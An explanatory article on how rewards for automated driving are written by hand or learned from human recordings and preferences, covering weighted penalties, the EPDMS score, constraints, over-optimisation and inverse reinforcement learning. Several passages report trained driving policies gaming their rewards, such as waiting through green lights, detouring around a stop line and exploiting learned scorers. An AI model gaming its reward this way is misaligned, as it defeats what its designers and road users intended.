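# Learning driving rewards from human preferences versus hand-written traffic rules

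## What a driving reward is and where it comes from

An automated vehicle chooses how to continue driving many times a second, so it needs some measure of which driving is better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists several things that good driving involves: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and the effects on everyone outside. In machine learning, a reward is a measure that combines such things into one number. Engineers can write the reward by hand, as penalties, formulas or rules, or fit it to evidence of how people drive and what driving they prefer. Many developers do some of each.

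A trajectory is the path and speed of a vehicle over a few seconds. Software represents it as a short list of future positions, each with two coordinates and a heading, whose spacing determines the speed. On NAVSIM, a public benchmark that scores planned driving against recorded scenes, a trajectory has eight such points at half-second intervals (*Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, 2026). A policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle senses into driving. The planner is the part of the system that chooses the trajectory to drive.

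In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, the reward strictly belongs to one time step. The total over a trajectory τ is the return:

G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action the vehicle takes and R is the reward for that step. Control engineers reverse the sign and call the result a cost. More commonly, and more loosely, a reward is any number that measures how good the driving is over a step or a whole trajectory. In a small example from NVIDIA's guide to training its Alpamayo driving models, the reward is the vehicle's progress, minus 10 for a collision, minus 5 for leaving the road, and minus a hundredth of the distance between the vehicle and a recorded reference drive.

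### A van in the lane

The following scene is invented. A delivery van stands in the lane beside a solid centre line, and a person is unloading at its side. An automated vehicle comes up behind, and its planner has three candidate trajectories:

- WAIT stays behind the van for as long as the van stands there.
- CROSS goes 0.8 m over the line for 4 seconds while the oncoming lane is clear for 90 m.
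- SQUEEZE stays in the lane and passes the person at a distance of 0.3 m.

*An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a car broken down beside a continuous line. A driver who strictly obeyed the rules would be stuck behind it, possibly for hours, although nobody would blame a driver who waited a reasonable time and then crossed safely. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), researchers asked experts about an automated vehicle stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, and a passenger was due at a meeting.

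Current driving systems sometimes cross lane markings without good reason. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on 20 systems that drove on real roads among simulated traffic in a national competition in China. Of these, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, including some over double solid yellow lines.

None of the three candidates is best in every respect. WAIT keeps clear of the person and the line but makes no progress. CROSS breaks the rule about the line and carries some risk from oncoming traffic. SQUEEZE makes progress, touches nobody and does not cross the line. A reward with terms for only progress, contact and the line would therefore rank SQUEEZE first, although few people standing beside the van would accept that ranking.

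### Four places where the measure acts

Developers can use a measure of good driving to shape a policy during training. Most policies start by imitating recorded human driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to train them further. First, small errors accumulate once the vehicle acts on the policy's output, until a slight drift in the lane takes it off the road. Second, two trajectories can be equally far from the recorded one even if only one of them brakes harshly, so distance alone does not distinguish them. Developers therefore let the policy drive in simulation, compute a reward for its driving, and adjust the network to make high-reward driving more likely. The robotaxi company Waymo trains its driver this way, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The vehicle does not need to compute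 the reward on the road, because the reward has already shaped the network.

The measure can also choose among candidate trajectories while the vehicle drives. In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) describes this arrangement at Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. One part of the system proposes many possible behaviours, another ranks them, and the truck starts on the highest-ranked one. The system repeats this many times per second with fresh sensor data. The ranking can only choose among the proposed behaviours. If the proposals for the van scene contain WAIT and SQUEEZE but not CROSS, even a perfect ranking cannot select CROSS.

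A veto, by contrast, passes or blocks a single trajectory without changing the order of the others. A rule requiring a minimum distance to people would block SQUEEZE but would not decide between WAIT and CROSS. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". That layer is itself AI-based, so a veto need not be hand-written code, although the limits the layer enforces are fixed.

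Finally, the measure can be used to judge driving after it has happened. Waymo's Critic model goes through logs of real and simulated driving and flags anything from a breach of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. Benchmark scores serve the same purpose for research systems. In the Chinese competition, a monitor in the boot of each car did this by comparing the car's movements with the traffic code.

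Errors in a measure do the most damage when a policy is trained to maximise it. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score rates a planned trajectory by how close it is to trajectories that people rated highly, and it checks the position only at 3 and 5 seconds. That may be enough to evaluate a policy that has never trained on the score. But a policy trained on it can let its position drift at other times without lowering its score, so the researchers added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds before using it for training.

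### Over-optimisation

The general name for this problem is over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The proxy is the measure engineers have, and the true reward is the quality they wanted it to capture. This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, the observation from the 1970s that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in language models, using a large fixed model in place of human judges. As optimising for a learned reward moved a language model further from its starting behaviour, quality first rose and then fell.

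*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured the effect in simulated robots, not cars. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips without knowing which clip the task's true reward favoured, and a network learned a reward from those comparisons. The researcher's judgements matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they felt able to decide. A policy that copied demonstrations opened the drawer in all 10 runs. When a planner started from that policy and searched hard for plans with a high learned reward, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Gentle search did not cause this harm. Across the paper's tasks, hard search cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the learned rewards still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out labels correctly.

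Their mathematics shows why accuracy on labels is poor protection. The gap between the gain a learned reward shows and the gain the planner really gets is at most

σ × s

where σ is the spread of the reward's errors across the candidate plans, and s is how strongly the planner concentrates on its favourites. With no selection, s is zero. For a planner that takes the single best of 256 plans it is about 16. An error common to all candidates does no harm, since it changes no ranking. The dangerous errors are those that differ from one candidate to the next, and a hard search seeks out the candidates that the reward most overrates. Those may be plans unlike any that a person has compared.

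The same thing happens with planned driving. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) took a planner that scored 54.6 on a hard NAVSIM test and let it search for trajectories beyond its own proposals, using a learned scorer as the reward. A scorer trained to judge freely generated trajectories raised the score to 56.3. Two scorers trained on fixed lists of trajectories lowered it to 24.7 and 40.1, although such scorers look strong when they only have to rank their own lists. Stopping the search early and also using the planner's own scorer brought those results back to 54.2 and 54.8, about where the planner began. The benchmark calculates its scores with a written formula, so they show how far the learned rewards depart from that formula, not from people's opinions of the driving.

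A policy can exploit a hand-written reward in the same way. Yang and colleagues warn that a composite score can rise because the policy exploits one easy component, even though its overall driving does not improve.

### Rewards and constraints

Many of these failures arise because every reward trades one thing off against another. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) repeats an example from Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road. If the reward gives a small penalty for each moment of waiting and a single fixed penalty for a crash, the total penalty for a long enough wait exceeds the penalty for the crash, and the best policy under that reward is to drive into the obstacle. With invented penalties of 0.1 per second for waiting and 10 for crashing, the two are equal after 100 seconds.

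A constraint does not trade. It divides trajectories into those the vehicle may drive and those it may not, and no amount of progress buys an exception. The difference is easy to see when the two are written side by side:

- with a penalty: maximise progress − w × violation
- with a constraint: maximise progress, subject to violation ≤ d

The weight w sets how heavily violations are penalized, and d is the limit on violations. Raising w brings the first problem closer to the second, but *CSPO* (2026) explains that for smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, the two typically coincide only as w goes to infinity. Very large weights make training unstable and the resulting policy too cautious.

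In the van scene, a finite penalty for crossing the line lets CROSS beat WAIT once the penalty for waiting is large enough, whereas a constraint against crossing never does. Adding a second constraint, such as staying at least one metre from anyone on foot, leaves WAIT as the only candidate, however long the van stands there. In some scenes every candidate breaks a constraint, so someone has to decide in advance what the planner should do then.

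Some designs sit between the two. The NAVSIM score, which *CLOVER* (2026) describes, multiplies an average of progress, comfort and time to collision by terms that can fall to zero when the vehicle causes a crash or leaves the drivable area. *RefineDrive* (2026) uses a layered reward that gives an unsafe trajectory between 0 and 1 and a safe one between 2 and 2.75. Every safe trajectory therefore scores higher than every unsafe one, and the reward still ranks the unsafe trajectories when no safe one is available.

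That ordering holds for single trajectories, but reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. A policy that earns 2.75 on nine drives out of ten and 0.5 on the tenth, when it drives unsafely, averages 2.525 and so beats a policy that always earns 2.2. Even with a strict ranking of outcomes, a policy can therefore trade safety for progress across many drives.

### Where the measure comes from

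Demonstrations are recordings of human driving used as examples. Bagnell explains that engineers at Aurora fit a reward that makes expert drivers' choices the most probable. Preference labels are people's judgements that one trajectory is better than another, or ratings that imply such a judgement. They can cover situations too rare to appear in the recordings. A person who takes over from the automated system provides a related signal. Written rules come from traffic law and from engineers. Aurora notes that the traffic code has some very clear rules for every driver but doesn't specify, for example, how quickly to slow down when another car cuts in.

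Each of these sources leaves the decision about the van to different people. With demonstrations, the drivers in the recordings decide, and some of them may habitually squeeze past. With preference labels, the raters decide, along with whoever recruited them and worded the question. With written rules, a legislature or road authority decides what the line means, and an engineer decides how large the penalty is for violating it.

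Knox and colleagues name a wider group of people with a stake in the outcome: passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and residents. They expect the proper weight of each to vary with the place and even the occasion. In 2021 they reported that they had found no research on how to measure how well a reward serves these people's interests. The passenger behind the van and the drivers queuing behind want to get on, the person unloading wants room, and an oncoming driver wants the other lane kept free. Which of WAIT, CROSS and SQUEEZE is best depends on how much each person's interests count, and it is far from obvious who should decide that.

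## Rewards built from hand-weighted penalties

The commonest written reward is a weighted sum. An engineer lists what matters, writes a formula to measure each item, and multiplies each measurement by a weight before adding them up:

R = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × lane departure − w₄ × discomfort

Most of the driving rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed are sums of terms, some with hand-tuned weights and many with no weights. Knox and colleagues describe an example published in 2017 with CARLA, an open driving simulator. The vehicle earned 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It lost 2 points for moving entirely onto the pavement and 2 for moving entirely into the other lane. Collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a weight of 0.00002. A crash itself therefore took away almost no points, although it ended the drive and so stopped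 the vehicle from earning more.

Suppose that in the van scene, the reward function adds 10 points for getting past the van, subtracts 3 for crossing the solid line, and subtracts 5 for passing a person at less than one metre.

| Trajectory | Progress | Line | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROSS | 10 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| SQUEEZE | 10 | 0 | −5 | 5 |

The planner picks CROSS, which seems reasonable. But SQUEEZE also scores higher than WAIT, so if an oncoming lorry rules out CROSS, the vehicle squeezes past the person unloading the van. To prevent this, the engineer must raise the penalty for passing too close above 10, but how high it needs to be depends on the other weights. If a colleague later raises the progress bonus to 15 because the vehicle waits too long at junctions, a penalty of 12 no longer stops it from squeezing past.

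Abouelazm and colleagues point out that engineers have no intuitive way to choose the right weights, and that the best weights may change with the manoeuvre or surroundings. None of the rewards they reviewed adapted to the driving context.

### Eight checks on a reward

In 2021 Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, which had appeared between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. They looked for eight problems:

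1. The reward pays for a manner of driving instead of a result (unsafe reward shaping).
2. It ranks two trajectories in the opposite order to the one people agree on.
3. It tolerates more risk than people do.
4. It contains a loophole that a policy can learn to use.
5. It omits something that matters.
6. It counts the same outcome twice.
7. Its designers tuned it by trial and error until the trained policy looked right.
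8. Its published description is incomplete.

Any of the first four is a fault in the reward itself. The other four are warnings that call for a closer look.

Reward shaping means adding reward for behaviour that usually leads to good results, so that the policy learns faster. The researchers were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this. Some rewarded the vehicle for overtaking, or penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the wheel. These incentives are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some shaping methods guarantee that the best policy stays the same if the designer keeps the shaping separate from the true reward. Eight of the ten closely studied publications used shaping, and none of the eight made that separation. One team working with a racing game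 acknowledged that its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Tuning by trial and error was just as common. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used to tune it. Such tuning may also explain why the review found no spectacular loopholes, since designers would have noticed and fixed them.

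For the second check, the researchers compared a vehicle that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crashing vehicle the higher score.

### Kilometres per collision

The two rewards that ranked parking above the crash still had to pass the third check, which asks how much risk a reward accepts. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and let p be the chance of success at which setting out scores the same on average as staying parked:

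G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at that point:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

Each successful trip covers the full distance L, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half of it. The break-even distance is therefore

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × L

If a reward function gives 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −1,000 for a crash, ten successful trips offset one crash. A policy therefore scores better than a parked car if it crashes less than once per 10.5 trips, or 105 km. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. To make that crash rate the break-even point, the crash penalty would have to be about 8.3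 million points.

All nine rewards would have allowed a policy that crashed more often than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the drunk teenagers' crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. The roughness does not affect the conclusion, because even the strictest reward would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. One of the nine rewards came from the racing game, where a real-world standard does not apply.

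Low crash penalties have a practical use early in training, when a policy crashes constantly and a penalty of millions of points per crash may teach it never to move. The researchers reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. They also suggest expressing every term in money, which would give the weights a basis outside the engineer's judgement. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

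These findings describe research from 2017 to 2020. The checks did not quickly become routine. In 2024 Abouelazm and colleagues found no other method for validating a driving reward, and they considered these checks hard to apply by hand. But the design of written rewards did change, as some designers multiplied the terms instead of adding them, and others cut the reward down to a few terms and relied on far more simulated driving.

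### Multiplied penalties: the EPDMS formula

The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), used in the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark, multiplies its most serious terms and averages the rest. *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the formula:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The four multiplied terms cover at-fault collisions (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), driving in the lane's direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). The averaged terms are progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK), smooth continuation of the vehicle's earlier motion (HC) and consistency between successive plans (EC).

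If any multiplied term is zero, the whole score is zero, so progress can't make up for running a red light as it could in a sum, and nobody has to choose a weight for red lights. The averaged terms still allow compromise, for instance between comfort and progress, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes. The designer still has to choose weights for these terms, and full progress counts two and a half times as much as lane keeping.

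Multiplying also discards information about how severe a collision is. A light scrape and a high-speed crash can both score zero, so the formula gives a planner no reason to choose the scrape when one of the two is unavoidable. The layered reward in *RefineDrive* avoids this by still ranking unsafe trajectories.

If every term is either 0 or 1, the formula gives WAIT a score of 11/16, or about 0.69, in the van scene, because it loses only the progress term. CROSS scores 0 if the evaluator counts it as driving against the lane's direction, and 14/16 if it loses only lane keeping. SQUEEZE scores 1, the maximum, provided the time-to-collision term does not register the person at the side. Multiplying the terms does not lower that score, because none of them measures the gap between the vehicle and a person beside it. This missing attribute is the fifth of the 2021 problems and one reason a high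 EPDMS does not necessarily mean that people would approve of the driving.

EPDMS also has a filter based on the recorded human driver. Under the rule given in *PriorEye* (2026), if the human scored zero on a term, the planner receives 1 for that term, whatever it did. If the recorded driver crossed the line to pass the van and scored zero for it, CROSS would lose nothing for doing the same. The filter thus lets a written score accept some sensible rule-breaking without listing the exceptions, but it also excuses the planner when its breach is worse than the human's. The filter's details matter enough that *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after a correction to it.

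### Reinforcement learning on simple rewards

EPDMS was designed to evaluate planned trajectories. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a similar product for training. At each time step the reward is

rₜ = RCₜ × Π pₜ − T

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route completed during that step, and each pₜ is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when the vehicle speeds, for example, or drives uncomfortably. A collision or other major infraction ends the drive, so the vehicle can earn nothing more. T is a final penalty of 1 point for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 for anything else.

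The researchers had found a loophole in an older summed reward from a driving system called Roach. It gave the vehicle reward at every step for travelling at the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies therefore learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward during the next red. The new reward gives at most 100 points per route, so a policy gains nothing by waiting.

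The simpler reward also made better use of computing power. The researchers compared the two rewards using CARLA's driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions and has a maximum of 100. When they raised the number of samples per network update from 256 to 1,024, the score under the older reward fell from 34 to 2 because training became stuck on policies that barely drove. Under the new reward, it rose from 21 to 38, and it reached 64 with 300 million samples of simulated driving. A planner made of hand-written rules scored 73, but it had advance information about the test scenarios. On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, the trained policy scored 90.6 among vehicles that reacted to it, against 92.1 for the best rule-based planner. These gains are measured by benchmark formulas, and the researchers designed the new reward so that the policy that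 maximizes it also maximizes CARLA's score.

This reward fails the second of the 2021 checks because a drive that crashes halfway along the route earns about 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty, T, small to avoid punishing a policy for setting off before it has learned to drive.

GIGAFLOW, the system described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, keeps the weighted sum and trains on far more driving. It uses self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a simulated town and learn from one another's behaviour. Each town has up to 150 vehicles, and 38,400 towns run in parallel. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight processors, without using any recordings of human driving.

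The reward has nine terms. Reaching a goal or waypoint adds 1 point. A collision subtracts up to 3 points plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second, and crossing a stop line on red subtracts up to 1. Smaller terms cover comfort, lane position, reversing and time. Each simulated driver receives its own random weights and can observe them, so some are cautious and others reckless. After training, engineers can set the weights themselves. Lowering the red-light weight, for example, makes the same policy more likely to run red lights.

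Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan, against 92.2 for the best earlier method they list. In 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recorded data, the policy had 187 collisions, and they judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five. In a long simulation with safe settings, it drove more than 3 million km between incidents. That distance is not directly comparable to the human figure of 829,000 km, because the other drivers were equally cautious copies of the policy, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of inferring them from cameras.

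The weights behind this result would have failed the third check. At the safe settings, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 4 points and reaching a goal adds 1, so, ignoring smaller terms, the reward breaks even at about four goals per crash. The trained policy is much safer than that because it could drive carefully, and even a mild penalty makes careful driving score higher than careless driving. The break-even point matters when even careful driving is very risky, as on an icy road. People sometimes decide not to set out in such weather, but a policy trained with these weights usually would.

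The designers also had to adjust the simulation to suit the reward. In training, each 0.3-second step of delay reduces the value of future reward by 0.1%. Waiting 10 seconds at a red light therefore reduces it by about 3%, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 18%, which could make running the light worthwhile. The designers capped these red lights at 10 seconds and found that the policy also waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

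*Pictura* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) build on this approach but replace the list of nearby objects with rendered images. *Pictura* still adds up rewards for waypoints and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. *SPACeR* (2025), by contrast, warns that policies trained only to maximise a reward may behave unpredictably around people, and adds a reward from a learned model of human driving.

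### Whether written rewards are harder to exploit

Some researchers prefer written rewards, arguing that a policy can exploit a neural reward model's errors during large-scale training. *LaViPlan* (Oh, 2025) attributes this argument to the developers of a widely used training method, and trains a driving model with a reward calculated from its distance to a recorded path. The argument has some force because a network fitted to examples can give an unfamiliar trajectory a high reward for no identifiable reason, whereas a formula applies the same calculation to every trajectory.

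But a formula can be consistently wrong. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on real roads. Their two networks were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had far less training. The one whose driving they analysed most closely scored 17 to 29 on three CARLA benchmarks where GIGAFLOW scored 92 to 99.

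They inspected 110 of that network's red-light violations. About 84% arose because CARLA and their own simulator defined a violation differently. The other 16% came from a gap in the reward. The simulator penalised crossing a coloured stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the vehicle drove round it through the oncoming lane. The red-light weight was at its maximum in these tests, but the penalty didn't apply because the vehicle never touched the line. GIGAFLOW incurred very few red-light violations with what seems to be a similar reward, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

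The detour and the policies that waited at green lights are together good evidence that hand-written rewards can be exploited. Their faults are easier to correct once found, however. Sisask and colleagues could trace the detour to the length of a line on the map, and they propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red. A fault in a neural reward model can't be traced to a specific part in this way, and the usual remedy is more data. But a written reward doesn't necessarily reveal its own faults. In Tartu's case, the training reward registered nothing wrong, and the violations were found because CARLA had a separately written test for running a red light.

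Other faults are harder to repair because nobody has a formula for the missing behaviour. The Tartu reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians. The policy stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 test scenes. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15%. A penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian would be fairly easy to write. But the researchers have not found a general way to calculate whether a vehicle has given way at a stop line, and they suggest learning that from human driving instead.

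## Learning a reward from recorded human driving

Sisask and colleagues wanted to learn from human driving because they had no formula for giving way. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had the same difficulty with driving as a whole. They could drive competently but did not feel able to write down the weights that define driving well. Instead, they recorded someone driving and worked backwards to a reward that would explain it. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce a policy.

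### From recordings to weights

An engineer chooses features, which are measurable properties of driving such as speed, harsh braking or the gap to the vehicle in front. As in the hand-weighted rewards above, the reward is usually a weighted sum of these features, but the weights are unknown. The engineer assumes that the recorded drivers chose nearly the best driving available under some set of weights, and searches for weights that fit the recordings. A planner can use the learned reward to rank new candidate plans. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses this method with features for speed, comfort, traffic rules and safety, and keeps the reward linear so that people can interpret it.

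Abbeel and Ng find a policy by matching its features to the human driver's. They total each feature over a drive, discounting later moments, and average the totals over many drives. If μ is the list of average totals for a policy and w is the list of reward weights, the policy's value is w · μ, so two policies with nearly the same totals have nearly the same value, whatever the weights are. The algorithm looks for weights under which the human driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is small. A mixture of the resulting policies then performs about as well as the driver under the driver's own reward, even though that reward remains unknown.

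They tested the method on a simulated highway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The learned collision weight was −0.077 for a "nice" style that avoided collisions and +0.234 for a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced both styles, so the method can learn to seek collisions if the driver does.

### The maximum-entropy form

Many policies can have the same feature totals, and feature matching gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the probability distribution that matches the totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ is

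P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′)), with R(τ) = w · f(τ)

Here f(τ) is the list of the trajectory's feature totals, and the sum runs over every trajectory the driver could have taken. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, so the formula allows for drivers who usually, but not always, choose the best option.

Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to city routes, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

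Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same formula for five-second trajectories on a Los Angeles highway. They couldn't sum over every possible trajectory, so they generated about 30 candidates per scene by combining target speeds with lane choices. With weights fitted to each driver separately, the closest of the model's three most likely trajectories ended 2.07 m from the real one on average. The error was 2.68 m with one set of weights for everybody, which is a compromise between drivers with different preferences, and 4.50 m with a standard traffic model.

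### One weight update

Fitting starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly. Each weight changes in proportion to

recorded feature total − total expected under the current weights

Suppose a recorded driver in the van scene chose CROSS, and the three features are getting past the van, crossing the line and passing less than one metre from a person. With all weights at zero, the three candidates are equally likely. Two of them get past the van, so the expected total for that feature is 0.67.

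| Feature | Recorded | Expected | Weight after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Crossing the line | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Passing close | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The new rewards are 1 for CROSS and 0 for WAIT and SQUEEZE, which raises the probability of CROSS from 33% to 58%. But the weight for crossing the line is now positive, which would mean the driver likes crossing lines.

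A second recording mostly corrects this. On a clear road, the driver stays in the lane when they could have drifted over the line and made the same progress. The current weights give drifting a probability of 66%, while the recorded total for crossing is 0, so the weight on crossing drops by 0.66 to almost zero. More recordings of ordinary lane keeping would make it negative. The fit is complete when the expected totals match the recorded ones across the dataset.

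### Copying actions instead

Plain imitation, also called behavioural cloning, trains a network to output the action the driver took in each recorded situation, without learning a reward. The network can assign a probability to an action, but it has no separate weights for progress or crossing the line that an engineer could inspect, change or move to another planner.

Learning a reward can also require less data. In a simulated grid world, Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than copying needed. However, the comparison favoured IRL because their copying method acted at random in states where it had not seen the expert act, whereas a modern network would generalise from similar situations.

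### Why many rewards fit the same driving

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists simple reasons why observed behaviour does not determine a reward. If the reward is the same everywhere, all behaviour is optimal, including the recorded behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Two quite different rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal. In the maximum-entropy form, a driver with no preferences chooses at random and a driver with larger weights chooses more consistently, which deals with the first two problems but not the third.

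In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) examined 4,396 real traffic situations at an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk. In every one, they found some weighting of safety against progress that made the driver's choice the best one, whether they assumed that drivers responded to what others were doing, hoped for the best or prepared for the worst. Because all three assumptions fit every choice, a single choice is very weak evidence for any of them.

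More data helps only up to a point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited recordings. As an invented example, take a driver who brakes late for a junction. On a dry road, the car stops in time 99 times out of 100 and overruns the line once. Here are two possible rewards:

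- The driver dislikes overrunning: −100 for an overrun and 0 otherwise, an average of −1.
- The driver dislikes late braking itself: −1 each time, whatever happens.

Both rewards predict the same choices on dry roads, so no amount of dry-road driving data can distinguish them. On ice, late braking might cause an overrun half the time, so it would average −50 under the first reward and −1 under the second. A planner using the second reward would still brake late.

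Skalse and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity is usually harmless if the vehicle drives in the same conditions as the recorded drivers. If conditions change, the learned reward for the affected actions could be almost anything. This result covers rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. A more restricted reward leaves less ambiguity, but the engineer must again judge which restriction to choose.

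### Events the recordings hardly contain

The same paper shows that if drivers always act optimally, recordings of their driving reveal almost nothing about the reward in situations they never enter, except that it is low enough to make entering them not worthwhile. For example, recordings can show that drivers avoid hitting people, but not how much worse a collision at 50 km/h is than one at 5 km/h.

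The maximum-entropy formula shows why a collision penalty is hard to learn. If two candidates are identical except that one ends in a collision, a collision weight of −5 gives the safe candidate a probability of 99.3%, and a weight of −10 gives it 99.995%. Recordings without collisions always fit slightly better with a larger penalty, but the improvement soon becomes negligible. The final weight then depends on when the fitting stops, or on the extra term engineers often add to keep weights small.

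Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because that matched the drivers better than learning it did. An engineer therefore chose the weight that matters most for safety, even though the rest of the reward was learned from people. The weight was large enough to help rank 30 ordinary candidate trajectories on a highway, but that is no evidence that it sets an acceptable crash rate. The researchers also warn that their reward may not be usable for reinforcement learning, where a policy could produce driving quite unlike those candidates.

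### Habits that enter the reward

IRL treats what drivers often do as what they prefer, and drivers often break rules. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a web page that collects field studies, quotes a 1986 study by McKelvie in which most drivers stopped at a stop sign if another vehicle was nearby, but most only slowed if the road seemed clear. A 1988 study by McKelvie and Schamer put compliance at 15% when no other vehicles were present. Observers in Quebec between 1979 and 1985 saw 59% to 78% of drivers stop completely when there was cross-traffic. In Qatar, a study published in 2017 found that about 25% stopped completely, with and without cross-traffic combined. The rates vary with the place and the definition of a stop. In McKelvie's 1986 study, a stop had to last two seconds, which is longer than the law requires.

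If 85% of recorded drivers roll through an empty junction, a maximum-entropy model that matches them gives rolling a reward 1.73 points higher than stopping, since ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. A planner that always takes the highest-ranked candidate will then roll through every time. Officials have taken action over automated vehicles that did this. Always taking the highest-ranked candidate can also improve on human driving. If 70% of drivers stop when there is cross-traffic, and the features distinguish this case from an empty junction, the planner will stop for cross-traffic every time.

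Huang and colleagues include following distance in the reward as a feature called risk, which equals e raised to minus the gap in seconds. It is 0.14 at two seconds and 0.30 at 1.2 seconds. The car-following model they tuned for comparison had a desired gap of 1.2 seconds, although driving handbooks commonly advise at least two. The fitted penalty for risk is smaller when the recorded drivers follow that closely.

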